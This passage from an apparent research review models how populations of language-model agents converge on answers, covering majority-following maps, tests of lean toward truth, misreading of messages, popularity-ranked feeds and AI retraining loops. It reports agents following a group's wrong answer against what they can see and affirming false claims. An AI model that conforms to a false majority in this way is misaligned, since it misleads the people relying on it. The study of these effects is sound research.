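De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that larger groups can have more trouble agreeing. In their simulations, one agent at a time reads a list of every other agent's choice between two arbitrary letters, then chooses again. The researchers randomly swapped the letters between steps to cancel any preference for one of them. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing the first letter closely followed

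½(1 + tanh(β(2x − 1)))

where x is the share of agents that hold it. This is the logistic map with no field and a coupling of c = 2β. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. A lasting majority requires β > 1, which is the familiar condition c > 2.

Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force. Even after reading a unanimous list, an agent chooses the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a nearly unanimous group has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. This number is below one if β is greater than ½ ln N. The time to reach unanimity grows logarithmically with N above that threshold and exponentially below it.

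For most models, β falls as the group grows, until it crosses the threshold. The largest group that could reliably agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest number tested. The 2026 version of *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia) also puts the limit for advanced models above 1,000. These models are now old, so the sizes are a poor guide to current ones.

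The decline in β does not seem to come from an inability to count. When De Marzo and colleagues asked models for the most common letter in a list, accuracy did not fall rapidly as the list grew. GPT-3.5 Turbo could usually identify the majority letter in a list of 501, although it did not follow the majority even in small groups.

A population can also settle without becoming unanimous. With β = 2, a thousand agents have stable shares of 0.021 and 0.979. They would almost never all agree, but about 98 per cent of them would hold the same answer. Someone forecasting whether most agents will hold true content needs to know whether β stays above 1. This is a much weaker requirement than the one for unanimity, which is ½ ln N, or about 3.5 for this group.

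The two studies give different results partly because their agents read different things. Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time and remember five meetings, so their update rule stays the same as the population grows. In De Marzo and colleagues' study, agents read a longer list when the group is larger, which changes the update rule. A forecaster who adds agents therefore needs to measure the rule again only if each agent also has more to read.

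### What carries over to factual questions

Neither study uses a question with a true answer. In an interview in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo describes the setup as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Swapping the letters also removed the field by design, but the field often decides a factual question.

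For a given update rule and number of agents, noise has the same effect whatever the answers mean. Under the same rule, a larger population is more predictable but no more likely to be right. If the mean-field map leads to the false answer, adding agents makes that outcome more certain.

There is also evidence that the S-shaped response survives when agents have a preference. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* adds a field to the same formula and fits it to nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions. It then tests groups of each model that start with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model disfavours, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The position of the fold correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that side from those for which they returned to the favoured side. Most of the pairs were political opinions and tastes, so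 the test supports the form of the map but does not show how large the field is for factual claims.

Dolan also describes an experiment in which models answered questions that had correct answers, such as which lines in an image were the same length. The models were always right when asked alone, but some gave wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen them. Agents can therefore follow a majority against what they can see. The experiment tested only individual responses, so it cannot show where a population would settle.

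The critical sizes do not carry over, because they depend on the update rule, whose field differs from claim to claim.

### Choosing between a fixed point, a fixation probability and a simulation

Suppose a hundred agents only copy, half of them start with the true answer, and p = 0.315 and q = 0.300. The only stable fixed point is all true, so the rate equation predicts that every run ends there, but the fixation probability is 0.92. Unanimity also typically takes more than a hundred units of time. After eight units, the true share averages 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and only about six runs in ten have a true majority, so the right forecast depends on when the run stops.

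| Situation | What to use |
|---|---|
| One stable share, and a run many times longer than the halving time | The fixed point, with the standard deviation around it |
| Two stable shares, a start well away from the tipping point, and a run long enough to settle but much shorter than the wait to cross | The stable point whose basin contains the start |
| Agents that only copy, and a run that continues until everyone agrees | The fixation probability |
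| A short run, a start near a tipping point, a field near a fold, or any doubt about the other conditions | A simulation of the actual number of agents and rounds |

The simulation should draw each agent's answer from the measured update rule, in the order the real agents will answer. Running it a thousand times gives the proportion of runs that end with a majority giving the true answer, and the range of final shares. The forecaster should also vary the field and the coupling between runs, within their measurement errors. Otherwise the simulation includes the chance in the agents' answers but not the uncertainty in the rule, which can matter more in a large population.

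## Testing whether the agents lean toward truth

A large population follows its map closely, whether the map leads to the true answer or the false one. If populations settle on the true answer more often than their starting answers can explain, the update rule must treat the two answers differently. A forecaster can test for this by swapping the labels on the two answers.

### The symmetry argument

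Suppose the update rule stays the same when the labels true and false are swapped. Then an agent that holds the true answer and reads two true messages and one false one is exactly as likely to keep its answer as an agent that holds the false answer and reads two false messages and one true one.

Take a population with a true share of x and swap every label, so that the share becomes 1 − x. The map gives an expected next share of F(1 − x). But only the labels have changed, so the expected next share is also the old result with its labels swapped, 1 − F(x). Therefore

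F(1 − x) = 1 − F(x)

Because F(1 − x) = 1 − F(x), if x is a fixed point, then 1 − x is too. Differentiating both sides gives F′(1 − x) = F′(x), so the two points are equally stable. Setting x = ½ gives F(½) = ½, so an even split is always a fixed point. If there are three fixed points, the even split is the middle one, and the initial majority wins.

The same argument applies to small populations and to any network. For every possible run, there is an equally likely run in which each agent holds the opposite answer at every step. Suppose 60 of 100 agents start with the true answer. The population is then as likely to end mostly true as it would be to end mostly false if every agent's starting answer were reversed. As long as there are no committed agents or permanent documents on one side, only the starting answers or chance can favour the truth.

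In the rate equation, the symmetry requires e = d and p = q. For the logistic rule with k messages, it requires

h + k(u − v)/2 = 0

which means that the log-odds at an even mix are zero. An agent can meet this condition even if it leans towards the true answer when it reads nothing, as llama3.1:8b nearly does with twelve messages. The population then has a tipping point close to one half.

A rule can also be asymmetric on every claim without leaning towards truth. Agents that affirm every claim will be right about the true ones and wrong about the false ones. A test therefore needs both true and false claims, preferably true and false versions of the same claim.

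### Four ways to break the symmetry

Agents might favour the truth because they can check an answer or the argument for it, because they learned the answer in training, or because they find true messages more persuasive. A habit of agreeing with any claim also breaks the symmetry, but it favours the truth only when the claim is true, since the true answer to a false claim is to deny it. The table shows which answer each asymmetry would favour if it acted alone.

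| Asymmetry | On a false claim | On its true negation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound evidence or checking | True answer | True answer |
| Stored knowledge | Whichever answer the model learned | The same content |
| More persuasive true messages | True answer | True answer |
| Assent | False answer | True answer |

Reversing the wording distinguishes assent from checking and knowledge, but it can't tell those two apart. That would require comparing agents that can see the evidence with agents that cannot.

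If the inbox size is fixed, a forecaster needs to know only the combined effect of the field and the message weights. The forecaster has to estimate the two effects separately if the number of messages might change or if the agents might stop giving reasons for their answers.

### Early evidence of convergence on fact

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that discussions between language models tended to end in agreement with scientific fact. Ten agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo played people with different backgrounds. Their starting opinions were spread evenly from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a separate model scored the reaction.

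The 15 topics came from science, history and common sense, and each had a true and a false version. For example, the true version of one topic stated that global warming is real, and the false version stated that it is a government conspiracy. The average final opinion was −1.33 on the false versions and +0.52 on the true ones.

Half the difference between these averages is 0.93, which measures the agents' lean towards truth. Half their sum is −0.41, which measures their lean towards agreement, and the negative value means they leaned towards disagreeing. Fukushima objects that convergence on fact looks the same as assent when the true position is the affirmative one. The objection is fair in general, but assent doesn't explain this result because it would have produced agreement with the false versions too.

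The lean against agreement is less certain than the lean towards truth, because it rests on 15 topics with widely varying results. It may also come from the wording, since every claim was attributed to "Theory XYZ", which could make the agents doubt it. When the agents kept a running summary of the discussion instead of a full record, they leaned against agreement by about 0.6 on science and history but not at all on common sense.

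The lean towards truth weakened when Chuang and colleagues told some agents to believe only information that supported their existing beliefs. The final averages were −0.90 and −0.10, which puts the lean at 0.40, less than half its previous size. Opinions stayed almost as spread out as they were at the start.

### Mathematics questions and political statements

Of the roughly 10,000 communities that El and colleagues ran, 6,400 answered mathematics questions. The proportion with a correct majority tended to rise over the eight rounds, most strongly for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. A tendency to affirm claims can't explain this, because the agents chose between two numbers, such as 4√5 and 4√10, neither of which affirmed a claim.

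The agents could settle on the truth because they check the messages they receive. They had to answer without working through the problem, but each message gave one reason, and a reader might recognise a good one. Stored knowledge could also lead them to the truth. If each agent is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, coupling can turn that small lean into a large majority, even if true and false messages are equally persuasive. El and colleagues chose questions on which the models' repeated answers varied most, so this knowledge was probably weak, though not necessarily absent.

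El and colleagues favour a third explanation, that agents holding the correct answer have more influence on their neighbours. They refitted their rule with separate weights for neighbours that were currently right and those that were currently wrong. In all four models, friendly neighbours had more influence when they were right. Unfriendly neighbours also moved agents towards their own answers on average, but less strongly when those answers were wrong.

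Fukushima reanalysed the same logs and found no clear advantage for true messages. The reanalysis used 43,500 observations per model to relate each agent's next answer to the messages in its inbox, and treated whole questions as the independent units. It also included persistence, which El and colleagues' rule leaves out. The table gives the influence of a correct neighbour divided by that of an incorrect one.

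| Model | El and colleagues, extra pull only | El and colleagues, total pull | Fukushima (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.06 (1.00 to 1.11) |
| Gemma-3n | 1.71 | 1.12 | 1.18 (0.73 to 1.63) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.90 (0.76 to 1.04) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.38 | 1.17 | 1.14 (0.97 to 1.32) |

Fukushima compares the reanalysis with the ratios in the first column of figures, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In El and colleagues' rule, every neighbour has a basic pull of about 1, and a friendly neighbour has an extra pull that depends on whether it is right. The ratios compare only the extra pulls, and adding the basic pull to both sides of each ratio reduces the advantage of being right to between 11 and 17 per cent. That lies inside Fukushima's interval for every model except Qwen. The logs are therefore consistent with no advantage and,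 for three of the models, also with a small one.

A small advantage for true messages can still change the outcome, but only if the population starts close to an even split. If c = 4 and the field is otherwise zero, making true messages 10 per cent stronger than false ones is equivalent to a field of 0.19, which moves the tipping point from 0.50 to about 0.45.

The political statements had no correct answer, yet El and colleagues found that opinions on them also moved consistently, drifting towards the political right in three of the four models. A shared leaning can therefore move a population steadily in one direction for reasons unrelated to truth. The agents said whether they agreed with each statement, so if more of the statements leaned right than left, a tendency to agree could explain part of the drift. Rewording each statement to say the opposite would test this.

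### Reversing the wording of a claim

Fukushima ran this test on factual claims after finding that populations of llama3.1:8b usually settled on the false answer to four false climate claims. Before the new runs, Fukushima wrote down what each of three possible explanations predicted: the agents agree with whatever the claim says, they favour false content, or they return to what the model learned in training.

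The first set of runs used three true claims, such as the claim that human civilisation developed during an unusually stable period for sea levels. The second set used negations of the four false claims. Three added "not", and the fourth replaced "a non-problem, or even a benefit" with "a problem, and not a benefit". The 32 agents talked for eight rounds, and between 12.5 and 87.5 per cent of them started with the true answer.

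| False claim | Average final true share | Final true share for its negation |
|---|---|---|
| The polar bear population has been growing | 0.28 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Sea level rise is decelerating | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Building solar and wind facilities uses more energy than they produce | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ocean acidification is often a non-problem, or even a benefit | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The averages for the false claims cover only populations that started at most 62.5 per cent true. On the three true claims, the average final share was between 0.67 and 1.00 from every start, so the populations moved towards affirming each claim. Agents that preferred falsehood would have rejected the true claims, and agents relying on a fixed store of knowledge would have kept the same content when the wording changed.

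The test can't show that assent overrides knowledge in general. Fukushima chose the four false claims because the model was nearly undecided about them, so there was little knowledge to override. On a claim that the model firmly rejects, its field could easily be strong enough to stop the same tendency to assent.

Fukushima attributes the outcomes mainly to the field, but the message weights seem to have affected them at least as much. With the full prompt and an empty inbox, the agents leaned slightly towards denying the four false claims. Messages supporting a claim then outweighed those opposing it. Over the 17 claims used to measure the rule, a message saying the claim was true had 1.44 times the influence of one saying it was false (95 per cent interval 1.25 to 1.65). Nearly all of those claims were false, which explains why messages favouring false content usually had the larger weights.

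To check whether the opposing messages were simply badly written, Fukushima gave the same messages to llama3.3:70b. Its ratio on eight claims was 1.03, against 1.94 for the smaller model on the same eight, so the difference is due mostly to the model reading the messages. But the interval for the larger model runs from 0.66 to 1.64, so a moderate bias is still possible. With an empty inbox, the larger model denied all four false claims every time and affirmed three of the four negations every time, but it affirmed the polar bear negation only 42 per cent of the time. These were single-agent tests, and Fukushima ran no populations of this model.

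Not all small models tend to assent, either. Populations of another 8-billion-parameter model, qwen3:8b, always denied the false claim about solar and wind energy. They also affirmed its negation from every starting mix of answers when each agent read about four to six messages. With about eight messages, the negation had a tipping point near 0.35. But the model tended to deny the true claim about stable sea levels. Of 30 populations that started with 62.5 per cent true answers, 25 ended with the false one. So qwen3:8b didn't consistently follow either the wording or the truth. In Fukushima's calculations for 20 further claims, half of them true, the mostly false outcome was never the only one.

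The cause of the tendency is unclear. Fukushima tested a version of llama3.1:8b from which other developers had removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. Its ratio was still 1.24, so the training that teaches refusals is probably not the main cause. The version without instruction training rarely answered in the required format, which prevented a comparison.

### Drift on true and false claims

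Dhayalkar's *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports a similar measurement for eight models, using 15 true claims and 15 common myths. Drift is the average change in two agents' mean confidence after each hears the other's percentage. As with Chuang and colleagues' agents, half the difference between the drifts on true and false claims gives the lean towards truth, and half their sum gives the lean towards agreement. The table gives all four figures in percentage points.

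| Model | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims | Towards truth | Towards agreement | Populations on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.9 | +24.8 | −1.0 | +23.9 | Accept |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | +0.2 | +9.8 | Accept |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | +3.7 | −3.4 | Reject |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | +4.7 | +2.2 | Accept |
| Gemma-3-4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | +5.9 | +4.4 | Accept |
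| Gemma-2-9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | +7.4 | +3.4 | Reject |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | +13.8 | +5.0 | Reject |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | +6.7 | −1.7 | Reject |

The two smallest models became more confident in both true and false claims. The other six leaned towards truth by different amounts. That lean probably reflects stored knowledge, because the messages contained only a percentage, with no argument to check. Rising confidence in both kinds of claim might not mean agreement, since a model that tends to give high numbers would show the same pattern. Asking the models how confident they are that a claim is false would distinguish the two explanations.

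Rejecting false claims is not enough to show a lean towards truth. Populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected false claims, but groups of twelve real agents also ended below 50 per cent confidence in the true claim. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted the false claims that the 3-billion-parameter model rejected, so greater size did not ensure that a population would reject them.

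### Where the drift vanishes

To explain the false consensus, Dhayalkar assumes that each exchange changes the population's average belief m by the same amount b. If b is positive, then after T exchanges

m(T) = min(1, m(0) + T·b)

The assumption does not hold, although the algebra correctly shows that under it, belief would reach 1 from any starting point and the population would become certain of the claim even if it were false. If the smallest Qwen model's drift stayed at 0.248, a population starting at a belief of 0.30 would reach complete certainty in three exchanges. In the simulations with neutral messages, the model's populations had an average belief of about 0.95 after 30 rounds.

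Drift must depend on the current belief, if only because an agent that is 99 per cent sure can hardly become more sure. Let the drift D(m) be the expected change in belief when the average belief is m. The population settles where D(m) = 0, if D is positive just below that point and negative just above it. The average of D over all beliefs does not determine this point.

Suppose an agent's belief rises by 0.02 at each of the five tested levels from 0.05 to 0.65, stays the same at 0.80, and falls by 0.20 at 0.95. The average drift over the seven levels is −0.014, but a population that starts at 0.30 rises to 0.80 and stays there. The average is negative only because of the large fall at 0.95, a level this population never reaches.

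Two real models behaved roughly this way. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma-3-4B had slightly negative average drift on false claims, yet 83 and 88 per cent of their simulated populations ended up believing them. Groups of twelve real agents finished at beliefs of 0.73 and 0.79. Dhayalkar replies that the argument applies only to claims with positive drift. But with a negative b, the same reasoning implies that belief should fall to zero, the opposite of what happened with both models.

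The mismatch may have a simpler cause. The measured drift is an average over 15 false claims, but the populations discussed only two of them, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains. The drift on those two claims may well have been positive. If so, the error would come from averaging over claims rather than from averaging over beliefs, though the average is a poor forecast in either case.

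A better forecast uses agents' responses to peers who already agree with them. Near consensus, each agent hears a belief close to its own, so the consensus can persist only at a level m where an agent that holds m and hears m stays at m. Dhayalkar measured this response at each of the seven confidence levels, so a forecaster can look for the point where it changes from a rise to a fall.

### Misread messages

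A population can also drift because agents interpret messages differently from how their senders intended. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by storing each agent's belief outside the language model, as a number updated by a fixed formula. The model wrote a short comment expressing the speaker's belief, then estimated in a separate call how strongly the comment supported one side. The 20 agents discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads, and every agent heard all the others for 20 rounds.

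The estimates correlated closely with the speakers' beliefs (0.94 to 0.97). If the agents had read one another perfectly, those with almost no attachment to their starting beliefs would have reached a consensus near 0.50. The consensus was near 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, but 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

The GPT models made moderate opinions sound stronger on both sides, so most of their errors cancelled. Llama made every opinion sound more favourable to roads. Claude exaggerated support for roads but not for rail, and a belief of 0.35 was read as 0.24. Correlation can't reveal this kind of error, because adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change the correlation.

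The update formula shows how far a small error can carry a population. Suppose that readers always underestimate a belief by δ, and let κ measure how strongly agents hold on to their starting beliefs, which average b₀. With the memory setting that Akbar and colleagues used, the push from each message balances the pull towards the starting beliefs at

b = b₀ − δ/(0.3κ)

A misreading of 0.01 moves the consensus by 0.33 when κ = 0.1, the value in the consensus runs, but moves the average by just 0.002 when κ = 16. When Akbar and colleagues mixed stubborn and pliable agents, final beliefs stayed close to the theory's predictions for perfect reading.

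The railway question has no true answer, but a two-state population discussing a fact can make the same kind of error. If readers mistake one in ten true messages for false ones but never the reverse, they see a true share of 0.9x instead of x. This changes the logistic map in the same way as committing 10 per cent of the population to the false answer, so it raises the tipping point. Equal error rates in both directions only weaken the coupling.

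Weights measured from single-agent queries already include these errors if the same model writes both the test messages and the messages in the population. Test messages from a person or a different model could hide a misreading or introduce one.

### Newer models

There is much less evidence on stronger models. El and colleagues report an accuracy score for mixed communities of GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it measures how well their rule predicted the agents' answers, not how often those answers were correct. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from an invented question, which was useful for studying misreading but has no true answer for the agents to lean towards.

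Yu and colleagues' experiments with fabricated claims come closest to testing whether agents lean toward truth. In groups that could search false articles, honest Claude Opus 5 agents accepted far more of the claims than any model did when asked directly. A stronger model's greater knowledge may therefore protect it less when a false answer comes with apparent evidence.

Repeating Fukushima's wording test on a newer model would take few queries. The single-agent test at 70 billion parameters took 132 queries per claim, or about a thousand for the eight claims. The repeat would have to include some claims on which the newer model has no settled answer, because its knowledge of familiar claims could hide a tendency to agree.

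## When agents read from a pool of content they also write

In the models so far, a message lasted only as long as its sender's answer. A post or an article stays in circulation after its author has changed sides, and other agents can keep finding it and passing it on. If agents both read from a pool of such items and add to it, the forecaster also has to predict the share of circulating items that are true. That share can differ from the share of agents who are right, because agents may pass on few of the true items they find.

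Sharing an item makes it more visible, which gives it more chances to be shared again. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), language-model agents engaged with news more than four times as often when the feed ranked it higher as they did under two other interventions. The top of the feed is also the start of the text the model reads, so part of the effect may come from the order of the prompt. Repeated exposure can also lead to more sharing. In the simulations of *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reconsiders a post each time another neighbour shares it, so a popular post gets several chances to be shared by the same agent.

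The effects of such feeds on opinion are less clear. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that ranking posts by other agents' votes made the agents' final posts more alike in wording, but did not consistently suppress minority views across models. In the simulation in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025), a popularity-based recommender further spread misinformation that had already become popular. But the simulation assumes that misinformation is more engaging than other news, so we can't tell from it whether popularity ranking would favour falsehood without that advantage.

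### Learning from popular stories

*Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) models a pool in which falsehood has no such advantage. A question has two possible answers, and agents arrive one at a time. Each agent finds a story that supports the true answer with probability q > 1/2. It also reads a feed of K stories from the pool, endorses C of them, and adds its own story. A story starts with a popularity score of 1 and gains a point with each endorsement.

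The platform fills each place in the feed by drawing a story. With probability λ, the *virality weight*, it draws in proportion to popularity. Otherwise, every story has the same chance. Agents don't see the popularity scores, but they know how the feed works. They want to endorse true stories, and they weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule.

Let v be the share of all popularity points that belong to true stories. A story in the feed is then true with probability λv + (1 − λ)q. Each agent adds C + 1 points to the pool, and the *inflow accuracy function* gives the expected fraction of them that goes to true stories:

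φ(v) = (q + expected number of true stories endorsed)/(C + 1)

This function plays the role of the mean-field map, so its fixed points are where the pool could settle. Dasaratha and He prove that v always converges to one of them. For each fixed point that is stable on at least one side, there is a positive probability that v converges to it.

In one of the paper's examples, q = 0.55, K = 7, C = 3 and λ = 1. Suppose every agent endorses three stories from whichever side has the majority in its feed. If M(v) is the probability that at least four of the seven stories are true, then φ(v) = (0.55 + 3·M(v))/4. The next table gives the fixed points of this function for several virality weights.

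| Virality weight (λ) | Misleading steady state | Tipping point | Informative steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | none | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

At the misleading steady state for λ = 1, only about one feed in a hundred has a true majority, so an agent's endorsements add an average of only 0.03 points to true stories. Its own story adds an average of 0.55. Together these make up 15 per cent of the four points the agent adds, so v does not change. In the long run, 55 per cent of the stories in the pool are true, but only 15 per cent of the stories readers see are true.

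### Why careful agents can stay wrong

The misleading steady state first appears at a critical virality weight, about 0.76 in this example. Dasaratha and He prove that in large populations, following the majority is the only equilibrium for positive weights up to this value. An equilibrium here is a strategy that treats the two answers alike and that no agent would gain by abandoning if everyone else used it. Below the critical weight there is a single steady state, which becomes more accurate as λ rises because a story's popularity carries information about what earlier agents read. At or above the critical weight, every equilibrium has at least one misleading steady state. For some values of q, K and C, there is no critical weight, and misleading steady states never appear.

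Careful agents can't escape the misleading steady state because they can't tell from one feed which steady state they are in. Across all possible histories, most feeds lean towards the truth, so following the majority is a good policy on average. But in a population at the misleading steady state, the same policy keeps the false stories popular.

Agents become more cautious when λ is high, so the last two rows of the table would shift somewhat in equilibrium. Dasaratha and He calculated equilibria numerically for feeds of six, eight and ten stories. With ten stories and λ near 1, agents followed the majority only if it led by at least four stories, and otherwise relied on their own story. Even so, the population reached the misleading steady state more than 22 per cent of the time at every tested value of λ above the critical one. These figures are calculations from the model, not observations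 of people.

The first few stories have the most influence over which steady state the pool reaches. If the pool starts with seven stories worth one point each, the first agent's four points make up 36 per cent of the new total. After a thousand agents, the next four points make up about 0.1 per cent, so chance has less effect as the pool grows. A finite population of agents can eventually cross a tipping point by chance, but a pool that never discards anything settles permanently. If old items expired, chance would continue to have an effect, and the pool could presumably cross a tipping point again.

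Dasaratha and He also prove that a platform can avoid the misleading outcome almost entirely by changing the feed over time. The platform first shows stories at random, then switches to popular stories only after enough independent evidence has accumulated. In the example, the random phase brings v to about 0.59. This is above the tipping point of 0.48, so showing popular stories then raises v to 0.88. The method works only if q is above one half. If most of the stories that agents find for themselves are false, the random phase makes the false outcome more likely.

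### Deciding whether to check

Unlike agents in that model, users in Danenberg and Fudenberg's *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2026) can, with effort, investigate a story before endorsing it. Each user draws a random story from the platform, sees how interesting it is, and decides how much attention to give to checking whether it is true. Sharing the story adds a fixed number of copies to the platform. One new true story and a fixed number of new false ones also arrive each period.

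Users like sharing true and interesting stories, and never share one they recognise as false. A fraction θ of false stories look true to a reader who pays no attention. If f is the probability that a story of a given interest level is false, L is the loss from sharing such a story, and paying attention with probability a costs βa², the best level of attention is

a = L·θ·f/(2β)

Users therefore check more as false stories become more common, until sharing is no longer worthwhile. They then stop both checking and sharing.

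The table applies the formula to one of the paper's numerical examples, with θ = 0.9 and β = 1. A given reader finds a true story very interesting half the time, and a false one 80 per cent of the time. A user who shares a false story loses 0.55 if it is mildly interesting but only 0.10 if it is very interesting.

| True stories on the platform | Chance of checking a mildly interesting story | Chance of checking a very interesting story |
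|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 7% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | not shared | 4% |
| 5% | not shared | not shared |

If users always followed one sharing rule, the share of true stories on the platform would settle at a single value for that rule. Danenberg and Fudenberg prove that this value is a stable steady state if it lies in the range where users prefer that rule. The only other possible steady state is the share at which users are indifferent between sharing very interesting stories and ignoring them. The platform always converges to a stable steady state, and if there are several, chance can determine which one. However, if the platform starts in the range where users share nothing, and the steady state for that rule is also in that range, the platform stays in that range.

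### False stories that outlast their supply

In the example, each share adds 100 copies of a story to the pool. Suppose hardly any new false stories arrive. If fewer than about 9 per cent of the stories in the pool are true, nobody shares anything, and new true stories raise the percentage. Between 9 and 15 per cent, users share only very interesting stories. They pass on about 69 per cent of the false stories they draw but only half of the true ones, so the percentage falls. Above 15 per cent, they also share mildly interesting stories, which include the other half of the true ones, and the percentage rises towards 100.

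The platform therefore has two stable outcomes, one almost entirely true and the other about 91 per cent false. The false outcome persists however small the supply of new false stories becomes, because users keep copying the old ones. Stopping the source would not be enough to end it, just as the fabricated articles remained after their author had gone.

Danenberg and Fudenberg prove that this kind of persistence is possible only if users who share only very interesting stories pass on a larger fraction of the false stories they draw than of the true ones. If these users are more discerning, the mostly true outcome is the only one left when the supply of false stories is small enough. A large enough supply makes everyone stop sharing.

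The model also implies that flagging a few false stories can be worse than flagging none, because users check the unflagged stories less. In the paper's example, flagging up to about 5 per cent of false stories lowers the share of true stories, but by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Flagging 90 per cent in the same example raises the share by about one percentage point.

Experiments support some of the model's assumptions. Danenberg and Fudenberg cite work by Pennycook and colleagues in which reminding Twitter users about accuracy improved what they shared, and warnings on some headlines made unmarked ones seem more accurate. The evidence for multiple steady states is weaker. Danenberg and Fudenberg mention two Reddit communities about COVID-19 that began with similar users and content. One became the official community, with stricter moderation, and attracted science enthusiasts,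 while the other became a centre for conspiracy theories. The difference in moderation could explain this even if each community had only one possible steady state.

### When AI systems retrain on the pool

An AI system that learns from public content can return old errors to the public as new text. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop. Their state is continuous. Instead of counting true and false answers, they measure how far beliefs are from the truth. If E is the average error in society and Q is the error of the AI system, the long-run equations are

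next E = (1 − δ)·[α(1 − μ)·E + μ(1 − κ)·Q]

next Q = γ·Q + (1 − γ)·E

People get a fraction μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Resharing and ranking multiply the errors people pass on by a factor of α. Checking removes a fraction δ of all errors, and a filter removes a fraction κ of the AI system's errors before they reach anyone. Bos and Bosi call the second equation the *AI social distortion multiplier*. After each retraining, the AI system's error is a weighted average of its previous error, with weight γ, and society's error, with weight 1 − γ.

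To see when errors grow, suppose E and Q both equal 1. The next E is then

G = (1 − δ)·[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)]

If G is above 1, society's error rises and the AI system's error follows it. If G is below 1, both errors eventually fade to zero. Bos and Bosi prove that G = 1 is the exact boundary in their model. The boundary doesn't depend on the retraining weight γ, which affects only how fast the errors change.

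The following illustration uses invented numbers, with δ = 0.2 throughout.

| Amplification (α) | AI share (μ) | Filter (κ) | G | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 | Grow |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.06 | Grow |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.98 | Fade |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.99 | Fade |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.93 | Fade |

In the second row, with γ = 0.5 and both errors starting at 1, society's error is 1.06 after one round, 1.11 after two and 1.16 after three. It eventually grows by about 4 per cent per round. If the AI system never retrained and its error stayed at 1, society's error would level off at 1.54. Retraining can therefore cause society's error to keep growing when it would otherwise level off.

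It can do so only if α(1 − δ) is above 1, so errors would also grow in a society without AI. Bos and Bosi conclude that greater reliance on AI requires stronger filtering, but their proof covers only values of α(1 − δ) below 1, where no filter is needed. Where a filter is needed, the formula implies that greater reliance on AI requires weaker filtering. In the table, raising the AI share from 0.2 to 0.4 makes errors fade without a filter, because AI text replaces conversation that would have amplified them.

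The crucial assumption is therefore that α can be well above 1. Bos and Bosi motivate their equations with agents that average one another's beliefs, but averaging alone gives α = 1, at which errors always fade. They add amplification separately to represent resharing, ranking and virality, and do not estimate it from data. The equations are also a linear approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show that small errors start to grow, but not where the growth stops or whether a second stable outcome exists.

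*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) studies a similar loop using DeGroot averaging. An AI system learns from the population's beliefs and feeds a summary of them back to the population. The paper measures learning by comparing the long-run consensus with an efficient estimate of the truth, so an AI system can worsen learning in this model without making errors grow forever.

*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that models avoid *collapse*, a decline in quality from training on their own output, if new data is added to old data instead of replacing it. Bos and Bosi's γ preserves the system's latest error, not a clean original dataset, so it does not offer this protection. If error-free data made up a quarter of every retraining set in the second row of the table, and the other three quarters followed the original equation, errors would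 fade by just under 1 per cent per round.

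## Checking a forecast against running populations

A forecast based on a measured update rule and its computed fixed points can still be wrong about a real population. Fukushima wrote down a forecast for llama3.1:8b before running any populations. The forecast failed, and the run records were detailed enough to show why.

### The registered forecast

The forecast concerned the fold mentioned earlier. Fukushima used the field and message weights measured on 17 climate claims to calculate that the mostly false outcome vanishes once agents read fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others on average. Below that number, even a small true minority should grow into a majority. Fukushima saved this forecast and the criteria for judging it in a file on 23 August 2026.

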